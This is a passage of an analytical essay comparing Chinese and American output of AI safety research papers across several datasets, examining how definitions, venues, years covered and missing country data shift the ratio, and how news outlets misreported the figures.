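China was probably not unusual in this. The 2026 study that classified papers at three leading conferences found 101 papers from all countries on frontier safety and misalignment in 2023. Stanford HAI found 992 on responsible AI at six conferences that year. The definitions don't match Concordia AI's or ETO's, but the proportion is similar.

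Updating the comparison with Concordia AI's latest figure could be misleading. Multiplying the 57 papers from April 2026 by 12 gives 684 a year, which would be 61% of ETO's yearly average, or 32% of the estimate for 2024. Frontier work would then seem to have become a large part of Chinese safety research.

Most of that jump comes from dividing a 2026 number by an older total. ETO's data stop at 2024, and Chinese output, broadly defined, was growing by about 36% a year. At that rate, it would reach about 3,900 articles in 2026, and 684 would be 17% of them. But nobody has counted the 2026 articles, so 17% is only a guess.

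A single month is also a poor basis for a yearly rate. Multiplying the 36 papers of June 2025 by 12 gives 432 a year. Given random variation alone, a monthly count of 57 is consistent with an underlying rate of roughly 500 to 860 a year. The count may also have risen partly because researchers have switched to larger models.

### Mix of subfields

ETO's pages for safety and adversarial machine learning use the same database, period and crediting rule, but the ratio is 2.6 times as high on the adversarial page. Some of the gap may arise because ETO probably selects adversarial articles more loosely than safety articles.

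CSET's 2022 study, which applied one method to every subfield, also found China stronger in robustness than in interpretability. This is better evidence that the mix of subfields matters, but without national figures it can't show how much.

Research on companies' responsible AI practices is an extreme case in the other direction. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical papers published from 2019 to August 2025. Authors at American organisations contributed to 73 of them (45.3%), and authors at British organisations to 16.7%. Finland, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands had about a dozen papers each.

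The review doesn't list China among the significant contributors. If that means China had fewer than a dozen papers, the China-to-US ratio is below about 0.16, roughly a ninth of the ratio for adversarial research. Where the studies were done probably explains much of this gap. Researchers in this area interview or observe people at companies, and 130 of the papers had participants from the United States, while only nine had any from Asia.

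A safety count that includes a lot of this work would therefore make the field look heavily Western, while one that includes a lot of work on attacks would make it look Chinese. ETO doesn't break down its safety articles by both subfield and country, so we can't tell how much this contributes to its 0.57. We also can't fully separate the effects of breadth and mix, because a wider definition of safety affects the ratio only by changing the mix of subfields.

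### Choice of venues

Stanford HAI's 2025 edition and ETO's online table cover the same six years, so they are the best pair for testing how the choice of venues affects the ratio. It is 0.35 in HAI's conference papers and 0.57 in ETO's much larger set of articles.

Both figures could be correct if American organisations have a bigger lead at the top conferences than elsewhere. Stanford HAI's total of 4,428 papers is about 8% of ETO's 56,000. If all of those papers were also in ETO's count, removing them would leave 5,672 Chinese credits and 8,671 American ones, a ratio of 0.65.

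ETO's citation figures count against one possible explanation for the gap, that Chinese researchers publish many safety papers but few good enough for selective conferences. The ratio is almost the same among top-cited safety papers as among all safety papers. Citations and peer review measure different things, but a large gap in quality should show up in both.

Which conferences are counted may matter more, since none of Stanford HAI's six specialises in computer vision or security, where Chinese researchers are strong. Stanford HAI's definition also differs from ETO's, so the 1.6-fold gap reflects both venue and definition, and the effect of venue alone could be larger or smaller.

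### Years covered

Changing the years has the largest effect of the five, and the evidence for it is the clearest. ETO's growth rates, which come from a single version of its data, imply that the 2024 ratio was 2.8 times the 2019 ratio.

The shift is part of a wider one in AI research. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) finds that China's share of all AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% by 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to less than 25%. A count of recent papers will therefore tend to show a higher Chinese share than a count that goes back further, whatever branch of AI it covers.

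Comparing ETO's three editions is less reliable because data revisions seem to account for about a third of the rise in the ratio.

A year of growth can't explain Stanford HAI's ratio for 2025. Its ratio for 2024 was 0.41, and at ETO's growth rates that would rise by about 23% in a year, to 0.50. The published figure is 2.06, about four times as high. Changes in venue or definition can't explain the gap either, because Stanford HAI counted the same kind of conference papers on the same four topics in both years. That leaves either an abrupt change in who publishes at these conferences or an error.

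### Papers with no known country

Leaving countries out of a count mainly affects global shares. For 2019 to 2024, the American share is 21% in ETO's count and 71% in Stanford HAI's, while the Chinese share is 12% and 25%, respectively.

If the papers with no known country resemble the rest, dropping them raises every country's share by the same factor. China's share is about twice as high in Stanford HAI's count as in ETO's, so missing data could at most double each country's share. But doubling ETO's American share gives only about 43%, far below Stanford HAI's 71%. The rest of the American gap must come from differences in venues and definitions.

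Even a doubling is probably too much, since it would require about half of ETO's articles to have no known country.

The effect on the ratio depends on which countries the missing papers came from. If 15,000 articles had no country listed, and half were actually Chinese and half American, including them would raise the ratio from 0.57 to 0.74. If they were divided in the same proportion as the articles with known countries, the ratio wouldn't change. ETO publishes nothing that would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

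### How the figures go wrong in use

ETO's April 2024 release included several percentages that are easy to confuse. Safety papers made up 2% of AI papers worldwide and 1% of China's AI papers, a measure of safety intensity. China contributed to 12% of the world's safety papers, which is its global share.

Semafor reported the first two correctly but left out the third. Without it, a reader could mistake the article's 1% for China's share of world safety research and be wrong by a factor of twelve. Semafor also referred to 30,000 safety papers "over five years", but ETO's figure covers six years, from 2017 to 2022. That error raises the implied yearly average from 5,000 papers to 6,000.

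DailyAI put safety's share of AI research at "less than 2%" in its summary and at 2% in the article itself. ETO's estimate was 2%, though its rounded totals of 30,000 safety articles and 1.2 million AI articles come to 2.5%. DailyAI also described China as "lagging behind" the United States, which was true, since China had fewer than a third as many articles. But ETO ranked China second in the world, and DailyAI's readers could easily conclude that it was behind most other countries as well.

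The confusion between affiliation and nationality began with ETO. Its first summary gave percentages for "American authors" and "Chinese authors", and Semafor repeated "American authors". ETO's second summary mostly used more careful wording, such as "Chinese-affiliated authors", but some of the loose wording remains in the notes to its online table.

Old editions can mislead readers because they stay online. ETO's first summary describes its total as the "latest estimates" and its second refers to the "latest data", and both pages still read that way in late 2026. Anyone who finds the first one through a search will think the United States produces 40% of safety articles, nearly double the current 21%. The Chinese figure is 12% on both pages, so checking that number alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Semafor's intensity figures ended in 2021, so they were already somewhat old when it published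 them.

An accurate growth figure can still mislead if it is given without a base. Tse wrote in *Time* in 2025 that the volume of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had "more than doubled over the past year". This fits Concordia AI's count, which rose from nearly 15 papers a month in early 2024 to around 36 in June 2025. But that is an increase of only about 21 papers a month, and the claim comes without a Western figure for comparison. It is also true only of frontier safety research, since Chinese safety research in the broad sense was growing by only about 36% a year.

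Sheehan's article avoids these problems by being vaguer. It cites "a growing number of research papers", alongside public statements and government documents, as one sign that China takes AI safety more seriously. The counts support that sentence, but they wouldn't support adding that China is catching up in frontier safety research, because no count compares the two countries on that subject.

### Correcting one sentence

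Semafor wrote that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by "American authors" from 2017 to 2021 were on safety, and that the figure for China was 1%. Anyone using this comparison in late 2026 would need to make several changes to it.

1. Replace "American authors" with authors at organisations in the United States, and do the same for China.
2. Replace the old period with 2019 to 2024. The totals are now 261,681 American AI articles and 459,932 Chinese ones.
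3. Keep a decimal place, giving 4.5% and 1.5%, because 5% and 1% exaggerate the difference.
4. State that the articles are in English and that safety has its broad sense.
5. Add China's number of safety articles and its global share, so that nobody mistakes the 1.5% for either.

The corrected version takes two sentences:

From 2019 to 2024, about 4.5% of English-language AI articles with an author at an American organisation were about safety in the broad sense, compared with about 1.5% of those with an author at a Chinese organisation. Because China publishes so much AI research, the Chinese share still came to 6,772 safety articles, at least 12% of the world total and 57% of the American number.
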